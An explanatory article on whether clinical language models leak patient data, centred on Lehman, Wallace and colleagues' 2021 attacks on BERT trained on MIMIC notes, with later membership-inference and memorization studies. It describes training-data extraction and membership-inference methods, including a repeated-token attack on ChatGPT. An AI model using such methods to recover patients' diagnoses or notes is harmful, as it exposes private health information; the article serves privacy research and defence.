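# Patient privacy and the value of clinical language models: the work of Byron Wallace and Eric Lehman

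## Who wrote the two papers, and what do they ask?

A clinical language model is a language model trained on clinical notes, the free text that doctors and nurses write about their patients. Researchers have used these models to predict which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days and to find follow-up instructions in discharge summaries. The notes are private and training on them takes a lot of computing, which raises two questions. If the notes named real patients, would it be safe to share the model? And is the model worth having now that general models, trained mostly on ordinary web text, can pass medical exams?

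In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested the safety of a trained model by trying to extract patients' illnesses from it, mostly without success. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) compared 12 models on three tasks built from hospital notes and favoured small specialised ones.

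### The authors

Eric Lehman is the only person who worked on both papers. He is joint first author of the 2021 paper with Sarthak Jain of Northeastern University in Boston. Lehman was then a graduate student at MIT with a second affiliation at Northeastern. Byron Wallace, a computer scientist at Northeastern, is listed last, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. The other two authors are Karl Pichotta of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre and Yoav Goldberg of Bar Ilan University and the Allen Institute for AI.

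Wallace is not an author of the 2023 paper. Its ten authors are, in order, Eric Lehman, Evan Hernandez, Diwakar Mahajan, Jonas Wulff, Micah Smith, Zachary Ziegler, Daniel Nadler, Peter Szolovits, Alistair Johnson and Emily Alsentzer. Six of them (Lehman, Hernandez, Wulff, Smith, Ziegler and Nadler) listed an affiliation with Xyla, the company behind the medical search service OpenEvidence; Lehman and Hernandez also listed MIT. Szolovits was at MIT, Mahajan at IBM Research, Johnson at the Hospital for Sick Children, and Alsentzer at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School. Lehman and colleagues won a best paper award for the work at CHIL, the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning. They cite the 2021 paper when raising the concern that a model trained on hospital records may retain patients' information.

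Several of these people had a stake in whether the field still needed clinical models and clinical data. Alsentzer had led the work on ClinicalBERT, one of the first publicly downloadable clinical models, and Johnson and Szolovits had helped to build the collection of hospital records that both papers use. That is no reason to distrust the measurements, and the authors released their code.

Lehman and Wallace worked together before 2021. In *How a Data Science Professor May Help Your Doctor*, a profile of Wallace for Northeastern, Geary describes how Lehman, still an undergraduate, joined Wallace on a work placement in a project on reports of clinical trials and became first author of the resulting paper. In *Practical Considerations For the Deployment of Clinical NLP Systems*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, Lehman (2024) thanks Wallace as a mentor and thesis reader. The thesis has a chapter on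 each of the two papers, though Wallace co-wrote only the one on privacy. Lehman draws on both to argue that a model pretrained on clinical text is an efficient, effective and privacy-conscious choice for a hospital.

Wallace has also spoken about other aspects of clinical models. In the abstract of his MIT talk *Helping physicians make sense of medical evidence with Large Language Models*, he describes notes in health records as evidence that doctors cannot readily use because the text is unstructured. He sees language models as a possible way to make this evidence usable, and names factual accuracy as a key difficulty. In *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, a Northeastern University article about racial bias in medical models, he said that if people want to use these models safely in health care, "we probably need to improve the methods that we have for interpreting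 them."

### What is in a clinical note

Zhou (2023), in the Harvard lecture *Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Medicine*, lists many kinds of clinical notes, including admission notes, progress notes, discharge summaries, and radiology and pathology reports. None of them reads much like a medical textbook. An invented but typical line might read: "72M h/o CHF, DM2, p/w SOB x3d. Lungs CTA b/l. No evidence of PNA. Cont home meds, f/u PCP 1wk." This means that a 72-year-old man with a history of heart failure and type 2 diabetes has come in after three days of shortness of breath. Both lungs sound clear through a stethoscope, and there is no sign of pneumonia. He should keep taking his usual medicines and see his own doctor in a week.

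The doubled "of" is deliberate. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, Lehman and colleagues quote a real report with the phrase "no evidence of evidence of fracture" and point to abbreviations that the notes never define, such as CTA, which means "clear to auscultation" in the line above but usually means a scan of the blood vessels in a radiology report. Medical journal articles are fluent and edited, so a model trained on many of them may still misinterpret a nurse's shorthand. This is the main argument for training on the notes themselves.

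Clinicians also copy text from one note into the next. Lehman considers this a privacy problem because a detail about one patient can recur in the same record, and models are more likely to retain text that appears often in their training data.

### What the law protects, and what MIMIC is

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts the disclosure of protected health information (PHI), which is health information that can be tied to an identifiable person. A hospital therefore cannot simply send its notes to a research group elsewhere. It can share them if it first deidentifies them by removing names, dates and other identifiers, because HIPAA does not apply to fully deidentified records.

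In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and How to Comply with HIPAA* (2023), a podcast from the American law firm Holland & Knight, the speakers discuss records that still had their date stamps and some free text. Such records are not fully de-identified. They count as a "limited data set", which a hospital may use and disclose for research but which remains protected health information. Protection also depends on who holds the record. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*, HIPAA's Privacy Rule covers a record held by a hospital or a health plan, but largely stops covering it once the patient uploads it to a consumer chatbot.

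In a 2021 paper, Lehman and colleagues asked whether a hospital can share a model trained on patient notes that still contain identifiers. Removing identifiers from free text is slow, and no method catches all of them. The paper noted that a hospital might well skip this step for a model it meant to use only in house. If the model worked well, another hospital might ask for a copy. The first hospital could not share the notes, but the model is a file of numbers that contains no sentences about patients, and HIPAA was written with records in mind.

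Researchers without access to a hospital's own records mostly use MIMIC (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a set of deidentified intensive care records. To get access, they must complete a course on research with human participants and sign a data use agreement. MIMIC's makers removed the identifiers using automatic search patterns and human checking, and replaced patients' names with placeholders. MIMIC-III, the version used in the 2021 paper, covers 46,520 patients. Together with the later MIMIC-IV, it supplied about 1.2 billion words of notes for the 2023 paper. MIMIC's lack of patient names is a drawback for studying leaks, so Lehman, Wallace and their colleagues had to insert invented names for the 2021 paper.

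Researchers must take a course and sign an agreement before they can read MIMIC's notes. Yet Lehman and colleagues observed that people commonly post models trained on such notes for anyone to download.

### How the models learn, and how a hospital can use them

BERT, the model in the 2021 paper's title, is a masked language model. During training a program hides some of the words in a passage, and the model has to guess them from the words on both sides. Given "the patient was short of ____ and coughing", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, ideally a high one to "breath". The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more probable next time. Written out, it tries to make this quantity small:

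$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{the words left visible})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $M$ for the set of hidden positions, and $x_i$ for the original word at position $i$. If the model gives the original word a probability of one half, that position adds about 0.7 to the total. If the probability is one in a hundred, it adds about 4.6.

This first, general stage of training is called pretraining. A specialised clinical model has done some or all of its pretraining on clinical notes, either from scratch or by continuing from a general model. To use any pretrained model for a task, a hospital can finetune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of that task, such as sentences from discharge summaries, marked if they mention a follow-up appointment. Or it can leave the weights unchanged and put instructions or a few worked examples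 in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it works best with very large models.

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* considers how a hospital should choose among these options. The hospital might, for example, want doctors to be able to ask questions about a patient's hundreds of past notes. It could pretrain a specialised model on its own notes and then finetune it, which costs a great deal at the start. It could finetune a general model that someone else has paid to train, but it may need a bigger model to do equally well, and bigger models cost more each time they run. Or it could prompt a very large commercial model without training anything. The largest model in the paper's 2023 tests was GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

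Prompting a commercial model still leaves the hospital with a privacy problem, because models of that size usually run on a company's servers and the hospital has to send its notes there. With a specialised model, the notes can stay inside the hospital, and the concern becomes what patient information the model's weights may have retained.

### Why weights might hold a patient's secret

Language models are designed to learn general patterns, for instance that "short of" often comes before "breath", rather than to store their training text. But the training procedure rewards any correct guess, including one that comes from having retained a particular passage, which researchers call memorization. Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, gives an example. A model will normally complete "Mary had a little" with "lamb", but if one training document repeats "Mary had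 a little wombat" many times, the model may produce "wombat". The worry about hospital models is that one trained on records full of copied text may likewise complete a patient's name with that patient's diagnosis.

Until 2020, many researchers thought language models were unlikely to reveal their training data. Large models do about as well on new text as on their training text, and people took this to mean that the models had memorized almost nothing. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized and found that more than 600 matched the training data word for word. One sample contained a named person's address, email address, phone number and fax number.

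*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that ChatGPT had the same weakness as GPT-2. An attack based on repeated tokens made the model emit memorized training text.

It was unclear whether the result would carry over to hospital models. GPT-2 predicts the next word, so anyone can generate text from it by supplying an opening. BERT fills in blanks, so it generates text poorly. Lehman and colleagues still chose BERT because it was the model most used for medical text in 2021.

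### How to score a leak

Suppose that someone has a patient's name and the model, and uses the model to score how likely the patient is to have each illness on a list. The main measure of success in the 2021 paper is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen illness the patient has gets a higher score than a randomly chosen illness the patient does not have. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

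Take an invented hospital with 100 patients and five possible conditions. One of the patients, Ms Ortiz, has high blood pressure and gout.

| Condition | Patients who have it | Does Ms Ortiz have it? | Model's score for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 60 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Diabetes | 40 | No | 0.8 |
| Pneumonia | 20 | No | 0.3 |
| Gout | 5 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Wilson's disease | 1 | No | 0.1 |

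She has two of the conditions and does not have the other three, which makes six pairs of one condition she has and one she does not. The model ranks gout above all three conditions she does not have, and high blood pressure above two of them but below diabetes. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83.

A frequency baseline gets the same average score without the model, so what looks like a serious leak may not be one. The baseline ranks the conditions by the second column alone and gives every patient the same list. For Ms Ortiz, it gets four of the six pairs right, because gout is rare and ranks below diabetes and pneumonia. It gets all six right for a second patient, who has high blood pressure and diabetes, and five for a third, who has high blood pressure and pneumonia. The average over the three patients is again 0.83.

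The effect is larger in real records. The patients in the 2021 study had 6,841 different diagnosis codes between them, and the average patient had fewer than 14. Most of the codes are rare, so ranking them by frequency puts a common illness the patient has above thousands of rare ones the patient doesn't have. On those codes, the frequency baseline reached an AUC of 0.926. An attack that scores 0.9 on them may have revealed nothing about any individual patient, so it is useful to compare its score with the baseline as well as with chance.

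Averages can also hide a leak. The 2021 study tried to recover the conditions of 27,906 patients and averaged its scores over all of them. If the model had perfectly memorized the conditions of ten of those patients and nothing about the rest, the average AUC would have exceeded 0.5 by less than 0.0002.

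## Could patients' diagnoses be recovered from a BERT trained on their notes?

In their 2021 paper, Lehman and colleagues trained BERT models on hospital notes containing invented patient names, then tried seven ways of recovering the names or illnesses. None reliably linked a patient to an illness. They called the result of one attack, which used the model to generate text, intriguing but inconclusive.

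### Putting names back into the notes

Lehman, Wallace and their colleagues replaced MIMIC-III's name placeholders with a random first and last name for each patient, drawn from US government lists. Every patient got a unique last name, but only 11.5% got a unique first name. The researchers could have used a hospital's real notes with the names left in, but then they could not have released the data for others to check.

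Doctors and nurses seldom write a patient's name in a note. The notes mention only 27,906 of the 46,520 patients by name. Those patients have 1,247,291 notes, and 10.2% of these contain the patient's first or last name. (In his thesis, Lehman also counts 220,782 notes with a last name, which would be nearer 18%.) When the researchers tried to recover patients' illnesses, they left out patients who were never named, since a model cannot retain a name that was not in its training text.

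They drew up two lists of conditions. One came from ICD-9 codes, the standard diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. These codes do not always reflect what is wrong with a patient, so the researchers made the other list by running MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms in text, on the notes. MedCAT found 2,672 different conditions, and the average patient had 29.5 of them.

The researchers made the main models by training ordinary BERT, in its base and large sizes, further on the notes. To check that these were working clinical models, they reproduced earlier results on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

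They also built two models that should have been much easier to attack. For the name-insertion model, they put the patient's name in front of every sentence in the notes. For the template-only model, they replaced the notes with one template sentence for each condition that each patient had, such as "Mr. John Doe is a yo patient with pneumonia". ("Yo" means "year-old", and the number is missing because they stripped out digits.) An attack that fails on a model trained only on names and diagnoses is unlikely to work on one trained on ordinary notes.

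*Clinical BERT Models Trained on Pseudo Re-identified MIMIC-III Notes* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes seven models, some of them trained for longer. Anyone who qualifies for access to MIMIC can download them and try a better attack.

### Filling in the blank

In the simplest test, the attacker has the model, a patient's name and a list of conditions. The attacker enters "Mr. John Doe is a yo patient with ____" and calculates the probability the model assigns to each condition in the blank. The most probable conditions are the attacker's guesses.

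The scoring tended to favour conditions with long names, so the authors ranked each condition only against others with names of the same length and averaged the results. A real attacker who wanted a single list of guesses would have had to find some way to correct for this bias.

The AUCs were as follows:

| | Billing codes (ICD-9) | Conditions found in the notes (MedCAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | 0.926 | 0.933 |
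| Base model | 0.614 | 0.529 |
| Large model | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| Name-insertion model | 0.616 | 0.541 |
| Template-only model | 0.614 | 0.784 |

Every model beat guessing but did far worse than the frequency baseline. On billing codes, patients had an average of about 0.6 of the base model's ten highest-ranked conditions, compared with 1.3 of the baseline's top ten. The baseline had an advantage because its frequencies came from MIMIC itself, but the authors thought that frequencies from elsewhere would be similar. Adding the patient's name to every sentence made almost no difference.

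The attacker's best result is the template-only model's 0.784. That model's training sentences used the MedCAT conditions, so the attacker was in effect prompting it to complete its own training data, yet it still scored below the baseline. The authors repeated the comparison on conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, to check whether a few very common conditions were inflating the baseline's score. The baseline fell to 0.794, but the template-only model fell further, to 0.570.

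An attack that does worse than the baseline is of little use on its own. The model could still contain information about individual patients, which an attacker might use by starting from the diagnosis frequencies and adjusting them with the model's scores. The paper compares the frequencies and the scores but does not combine them.

Lehman, Wallace and their colleagues also had the model rank conditions for a blank with no name or sentence around it, to see whether it had simply learned which conditions are common. Its rankings correlated only weakly with the real frequencies (0.25 at most). The base model's AUC on billing codes also fell, from 0.614 to 0.496, but this could have come from losing either the name or the rest of the sentence. Using the same sentence with another patient's name would have been a better comparison.

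### Training a probe

A model may hold information that a fill-in sentence doesn't reveal. BERT converts any sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and Lehman, Wallace and their colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to classify these vectors. An attacker using this method needs both the model and the true conditions of some of the patients. The researchers took 5,000 patients and trained the probe on sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with gout", about half of them true. They measured how well it identified the true sentences in a separate test set.

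With the base model and billing codes, the probe reached an AUC of 0.917, nearly as high as the frequency baseline. But a probe trained on the condition alone, with no name, reached 0.932.

A probe that receives only the word "gout" must give every patient the same score for gout, so, like the frequency baseline, it can reflect only how common each condition is. If the model had linked names to illnesses in a form the probe could use, adding the name should have pushed the score above 0.932. Instead the score dropped, probably because the names gave the probe irrelevant detail to fit. The same happened with all four models probed, on both lists of conditions. One of them, ordinary BERT, had not been trained on the notes and still reached 0.917 without names.

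Differences in how common the conditions were could still have hidden a weak signal about individual patients. Lehman, Wallace and their colleagues therefore trained a separate probe for each condition. They sampled 50 conditions from each of four groups, based on how many patients had the condition, ranging from two to five patients in the rarest group to more than 20 in the most common. A probe for gout ranks patients rather than conditions, so it gains nothing from gout being rare.

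For the base model on billing codes, the average AUCs in the four groups ranged from 0.500 to 0.526. Across three models and both lists, they ranged from 0.439 to 0.577. Results on both sides of 0.5 look like noise, especially for the rarest conditions, which had only a few patients available for testing. These results are stronger evidence against a leak than those of the fill-in test, because common conditions cannot create or hide a signal here.

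### Comparing vectors

Earlier work on an older kind of model gave Wallace and Lehman a reason to look at the vectors directly. Static word vectors give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. In *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2020) trained such vectors on 400,000 consultation notes after removing 99% of the patients' names, to imitate imperfect deidentification. They then paired the remaining first and last names. Of the 600 closest pairs, up to 411 were patients' full names.

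A patient's name lay farther from that patient's diagnoses than from other diagnoses, though the researchers had expected it to lie closer. The difference was consistent enough to carry some information, but an attack that used this distance ranked a correct diagnosis first at most 8% of the time.

In a similar comparison, Lehman and colleagues took the average similarity between a patient's name and the conditions the patient had, and subtracted the name's average similarity to the conditions the patient did not have. They treated a difference above zero as a sign of leakage. On billing codes, the difference was −0.010 for the base model and −0.007 for the name-insertion model. Static vectors trained on the name-insertion notes gave differences of 0.019 and 0.017, both small compared with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

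Lehman, Wallace and their colleagues concluded that BERT's vectors did not leak. This test supports that conclusion less well than the probes do, because the signal that Abdalla and colleagues found was also negative. On the conditions found in the notes, the base model's difference was fairly consistently negative, at −0.037 with a standard deviation of 0.015. The frequency of the conditions could explain this without any leak. Patients mostly have common conditions, and if the vectors for those conditions lie far from everybody's name, nearly every patient will show a negative difference. The test cannot distinguish this effect from knowledge of individual patients.

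### Recovering names

A hospital would also have a problem if its model revealed who its patients were, even without their diagnoses. Lehman, Wallace and their colleagues tested whether an attacker could separate the 27,906 patients whose names appear in the notes from the 18,614 whose names do not. The attacker has a list of names and knows, for half of them, whether they appear in the notes. The attacker trains a probe on the model's vectors for that half, then uses it to classify the rest. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so an ordinary BERT should be unable to tell the groups apart, and it scored 0.498. The models trained on the notes scored about the same, with 0.508 for the base model and 0.501 for the large one.

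They then supposed that the attacker knew half of a patient's name. The attacker enters the first name, leaves the last name blank, and calculates the probability the model assigns to the correct last name. If the model has retained full names from its training, it should assign higher probabilities to the last names of patients who appear in the notes than to those of patients who do not. They also ran the test with the first name missing instead.

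| | First name missing | Last name missing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.510 | 0.503 |
| Large model | 0.506 | 0.498 |
| Name-insertion model | 0.562 | 0.517 |
| Template-only model | 0.625 | 0.733 |

The models trained on ordinary notes again did no better than chance. They had few examples to learn from, since only about 10,000 of the 77 million sentences contain a patient's first and last names. The two easier models did show a signal, with the template-only model reaching 0.733. Such a signal can reveal that someone was in the hospital's records, but not their diagnosis.

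That result shows that a BERT model can retain patients' names when the training text repeats them often enough, and that a simple test can detect this. The near-chance scores on ordinary notes may therefore be due in large part to how rarely the staff wrote a patient's full name.

### Generating text

For the last test, the authors adapted the attack that Carlini and colleagues used on GPT-2, in which the attacker doesn't need to know any patient's name in advance. BERT does not write from left to right, so the authors started with a passage of blanks and had the model fill in and replace words over many rounds. They generated 500,000 passages from each of three models and used a name tagger (a program that marks names in text) to find the passages with names. They then checked whether a sentence that named a patient also contained one of that patient's true conditions.

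For the base model, 23.5% of such sentences did. For ordinary BERT the figure was 12.2%, and for the name-insertion model 4.2%.

Ordinary BERT had no access to the notes, so its matches must be coincidences. The base model, which was trained on them, matched at nearly twice the rate. It may have memorized some pairs of patients and conditions, or it may have learned from the notes to name conditions common among intensive care patients more often, which will often be true of whichever patient the sentence names. The authors could not tell which was responsible.

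The name-insertion model had the lowest rate, though it should have had the highest if memorized pairs were the cause, since every sentence in its training had a name beside it. Lehman and his colleagues suggested that the rate was low because the model generated poor text, with many names and few conditions, so the result does not settle whether memorized pairs were the cause either. Names were much easier to recover from this model. When the researchers ranked the names in the generated text by how much more probable the clinical model made them than ordinary BERT did, 84 of the name-insertion model's top 100 belonged to patients in the notes, against 16 for the base model.

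The name tagger also mistook ordinary words such as "young", "date" and "yo" for names, and MedCAT sometimes mistook an abbreviation for a condition. Either error can produce a match even when the model has revealed nothing about anyone.

Vakili and Dalianis (2021), in *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?*, re-examined the base model's sentences and found that 28.3% of those with a patient's name contained a condition the patient did not have. They accepted a match on a first or last name alone, so a sentence about a John in pain would count as correct if any patient called John had been in pain. Coincidence is therefore the likelier explanation for much of the 23.5%. A direct check would be to shuffle the conditions among the patients and see how far the figure falls.

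### The limits the authors state

Lehman and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively simple and say more advanced ones might succeed. They also used only one collection of notes, in which names are rare. They tried to make up for this with the name-insertion model, which made little difference in most tests, but they accept that notes from another hospital might give different results.

The researchers chose which words to hide before training and made three copies of the text, each with different words hidden, so the models trained on the same blanks repeatedly. Choosing new blanks each time might also change how much a model memorizes.

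Finally, they tested only BERT. They expected next-word models such as GPT-2 to be more prone to memorization, and larger models to carry more risk. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) later recovered far more from a modern next-word model trained on identifiable notes.

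## Is it safe to release a model trained on clinical notes?

Lehman, Wallace and their colleagues mostly failed to extract patients' illnesses from their models, but they still advised researchers to "err on the side of caution" and to consider releasing only models trained on fully deidentified data.

Later studies support the caution. An attacker who has only a patient's name still learns almost nothing from a model trained on clinical notes, but one who also knows the patient's date of birth, and when and where the patient last saw a doctor, can learn much more if the notes contained identifiers.

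A released model can harm a patient in three ways. It can reveal that the patient's notes were in the training data, which matters most when the data come from somewhere like an HIV clinic. It can reveal a diagnosis. And it can reproduce passages from the notes, which may contain anything a doctor wrote down. An attack that does one of these things may be useless for the others.

### Detecting who was in the training data

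Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, tried membership inference on the models that Lehman and Wallace's team had released. In this attack, an attacker who has a passage from a clinical note tries to work out whether the model was trained on it.

The usual way to test whether a passage was in the training data is to hide some of its words, have the model predict them, and calculate the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A low loss suggests that the model trained on the passage. But the loss also depends on how predictable the passage is. "The patient was discharged home in stable condition" will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and a line of garbled abbreviations may have a high loss even if it did.

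Mireshghallah and her colleagues therefore added a second model, called a reference model, which had not trained on the notes. They used a BERT trained on medical literature from PubMed. The attacker calculates the loss of the same passage under both models and takes the difference:

$$\text{score}(s) = \text{loss}_{\text{reference}}(s) - \text{loss}_{\text{target}}(s)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discharge sentence has a loss of 1.0 under the hospital's model and 1.2 under the reference model, while the garbled line has losses of 2.5 and 5.0. Using only the hospital's model, the attacker would pick the discharge sentence as the more likely training text. But that sentence also has a low loss under the reference model, so its score is only 0.2. The garbled line scores 2.5 because its loss is much lower under the hospital's model than under the reference model.

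The reference model made a large difference to the AUC:

| | Loss alone | With a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Single passages, base model | 0.662 | 0.900 |
| Whole patients, base model | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Single passages, name-insertion model | 0.561 | 0.960 |

If the attacker accepts false alarms on 10% of passages from outside the training data, the attack using a reference model detects 79.2% of the training passages, while the attack using loss alone detects 15.6%. The reference model doesn't have to be medical, since the AUC was still 0.883 with ordinary BERT.

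The result for the name-insertion model may overstate how much names worsen memorization, because only the training passages began with a patient's name. A model trained on sentences that all begin with names will predict such sentences much better than the reference model does, whoever the patient is, so the attack may have partly detected the presence of a name.

Two studies from 2021 had found smaller risks. In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) attacked BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 without using a reference model. They measured leakage as the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. It was at most 7 percentage points, whereas the attack with a reference model reached 69 on the same scale. GPT-2 leaked the most and DistilBERT the least, and patients with rarer combinations of diseases tended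 to be more exposed.

Vakili and Dalianis looked for diagnoses instead. They re-examined the text that Lehman and his colleagues had generated, and used better sampling methods to generate more from the same model. The new text was closer to real notes, but sentences with a patient's name still contained a wrong condition slightly more often than a right one. They judged the risk of extracting training data from a BERT model to be small.

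The 2022 figures may be too high. The study's appendix describes the comparison group as 89 MIMIC patients whose data had stayed out of training, but does not explain how they were selected. The attack had to distinguish their passages from those of 99 patients in the training data. If the 89 were unusual in some way, such as their illnesses or the style of their notes, the attack could have detected that difference instead of memorization.

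The results for loss alone are weak evidence of this. At one threshold that Mireshghallah and her colleagues tried, the published figures give a detection rate about 21 percentage points above the false alarm rate. Jagannatha and colleagues, who held out 30% of all patients for comparison, never found a gap of more than 7 points. The comparison is not conclusive, because the models that Mireshghallah's team attacked may simply have retained more of their training data as a result of how they were trained. Running the attack on ordinary BERT, which was not trained on either group's notes, would show how much the groups differ to begin with.

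Even if the results are taken at face value, an outsider learns little from the attack. The attacker must already have text from the patient's notes, and learns only that the model was trained on it. Someone with a page of a patient's hospital record usually already knows that the person was a patient there. When Lehman and colleagues gave their attacker only names, their attack on the same base model did little better than guessing. The 2022 attack is more useful to a hospital that wants to check how much its own model has memorized.

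### What an attacker can do with appointment details

Ronaghi and colleagues asked how much someone would need to know about a patient to extract that patient's diagnosis from a modern model. Emily Alsentzer is the last author of both this study and the 2023 paper on clinical models. The team further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a next-word model with about 80 times as many weights as the base BERT, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients. The notes came from 192 small family practices and still contained names and dates.

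The researchers considered several attackers. The first knows only what an acquaintance might know: the patient's age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children. The second also has the patient's name, and the third has a list of medications as well. A fourth has the details in an appointment reminder: the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice. Billing staff or someone in the same household could easily have these. The attackers with the most access also have part of the note from that visit.

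For each attacker, the model wrote a clinical note about the patient, and the researchers checked whether the note disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV and abortion. They removed medications that would have revealed the diagnosis.

A model can predict a diagnosis without having memorized anything, since some conditions are more common in people of a certain age or sex. To test for memorization, the researchers assembled 200 patients from the training data and 200 from outside it for each diagnosis, matching the two groups on age, sex and number of notes. About half of each group had the diagnosis. If the model predicts the diagnosis better for the patients it trained on, the difference must come largely from their notes.

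| What the attacker has | Average AUC, six diagnoses | AUC, abortion | AUC, HIV | Average gain from being in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.000 |
| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.020 |
| Public facts, name and medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.024 |
| Appointment details | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.223 |

Adding a name made almost no difference, and even the medication list added little. With the appointment details, the average AUC was 0.223 higher for patients in the training data than for the others. For HIV the difference was 0.32, so without the training data the attacker would have done little better than guessing.

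The appointment details also led the model to copy at least 30 tokens in a row (words or parts of words) from the patient's own notes in 95.9% of its outputs. Each of those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, so the details of one visit could bring out text from others. Text repeated from note to note probably made this worse. Of the copied passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

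Not all of the copied text was private. About 36% of the memorized tokens came from templates, such as the standard list of symptoms a patient does not have. About 45% of the memorized passages also appeared in other patients' notes, and a few appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 people. A hospital that judged the harm by counting copied words would overestimate it.

The AUCs for diagnoses also need careful reading, because they cover only outputs that either attributed the diagnosis to the patient or ruled it out. Only 76 of 200 patients had such outputs for abortion, and 62 of 200 for HIV. Every output that attributed HIV to a patient was correct. But 79% of the patients in that comparison had HIV, compared with 0.9% of all patients in the training data, so an attacker who tried the method on ordinary patients should expect more false positives.

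The researchers also made some choices that probably increased the leakage. They trained only on patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, because they wanted an upper bound on the harm. They went through the notes three times and tested the model after the third pass, although its loss on new patients' notes had been lowest after the first, when a hospital would have had good reason to stop. They tested one model on one collection of notes, and did not give it the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. That training might reduce copying, or it might make the model more willing to answer questions about patients.

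These results extend the 2021 findings more than they contradict them. A name alone revealed very little in either study. Lehman, Wallace and their colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew appointment details, and MIMIC's notes would have been poorly suited to that test because few of them contain a name. The family practices' notes put the visit date, doctor and practice near the top, just before the medical content, so the model had many chances to learn what followed those details. The model was also much larger and trained to predict the next word, and Lehman and colleagues had expected both traits to increase the risk.

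### Does deidentification solve the problem?

Ronaghi and her colleagues used identifiable notes, which the 2021 paper had advised against for any model meant for release. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) explains that US law gives a hospital two ways to deidentify notes. The hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, a method called Safe Harbor, or have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is minimal.

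Deidentification does not stop a model from memorizing. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model built on Llama 2 and trained partly on MIMIC-III's deidentified notes. They prompted it with 50 tokens from a note. In 15.3% of cases, its continuation contained 30 tokens in a row from the original, compared with 0.1% for a Llama 2 model without the medical training. The copied passages might describe someone's illness in detail, but MIMIC's makers had already removed the patient's name.

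The same researchers also finetuned a Llama 3 model to predict diagnoses from 10,000 records at Yale's hospitals, with the identifiers left in. Its outputs reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The one example they give of a name is a doctor's. Stopping the training early may not prevent this. When they finetuned a second model, Med-Llama-3, on the same records, its memorization had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but its diagnoses were most accurate after the seventh.

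Li and colleagues argue that automatic deidentification may not be enough. When they read 200 of the outputs, they found 30 identifiers that their detection tool had missed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 23 of the 30 were the patient's gender, which is not one of the 18 Safe Harbor identifiers. A better reason is that they found 98 other details that were sensitive but were not identifiers, including drug and alcohol use, family relationships and unusual treatments. Removing names and dates leaves these details in place, and many of them make the notes medically useful.

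Whether anyone could connect such details to a person depends on what else they know. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied this in a model trained on lists of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests from MIMIC-IV, not on notes. Given only a patient's age, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses only slightly better than chance, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.62. Given the first 50 codes in the patient's record, it reached 0.72 to 0.75, even though the researchers had removed the codes that directly concerned the diagnosis.

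Much of that rise could be ordinary medical prediction. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, as a doctor might. In another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a history of falls. The researchers flagged this as possible memorization because they saw no relevant clue in the record, though the falls may be one. To distinguish memorization from medical prediction, they changed only the patient's age. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may have been relying on one person's record. In the two examples they describe, the prediction held for people of similar age, which suggests a general pattern.

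Tonekaboni and colleagues also tried membership inference on this model and found no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data. They still advise more caution with patients who have a rare diagnosis or are over 85, because there are few such people and a leaked record is easier to trace to one of them.

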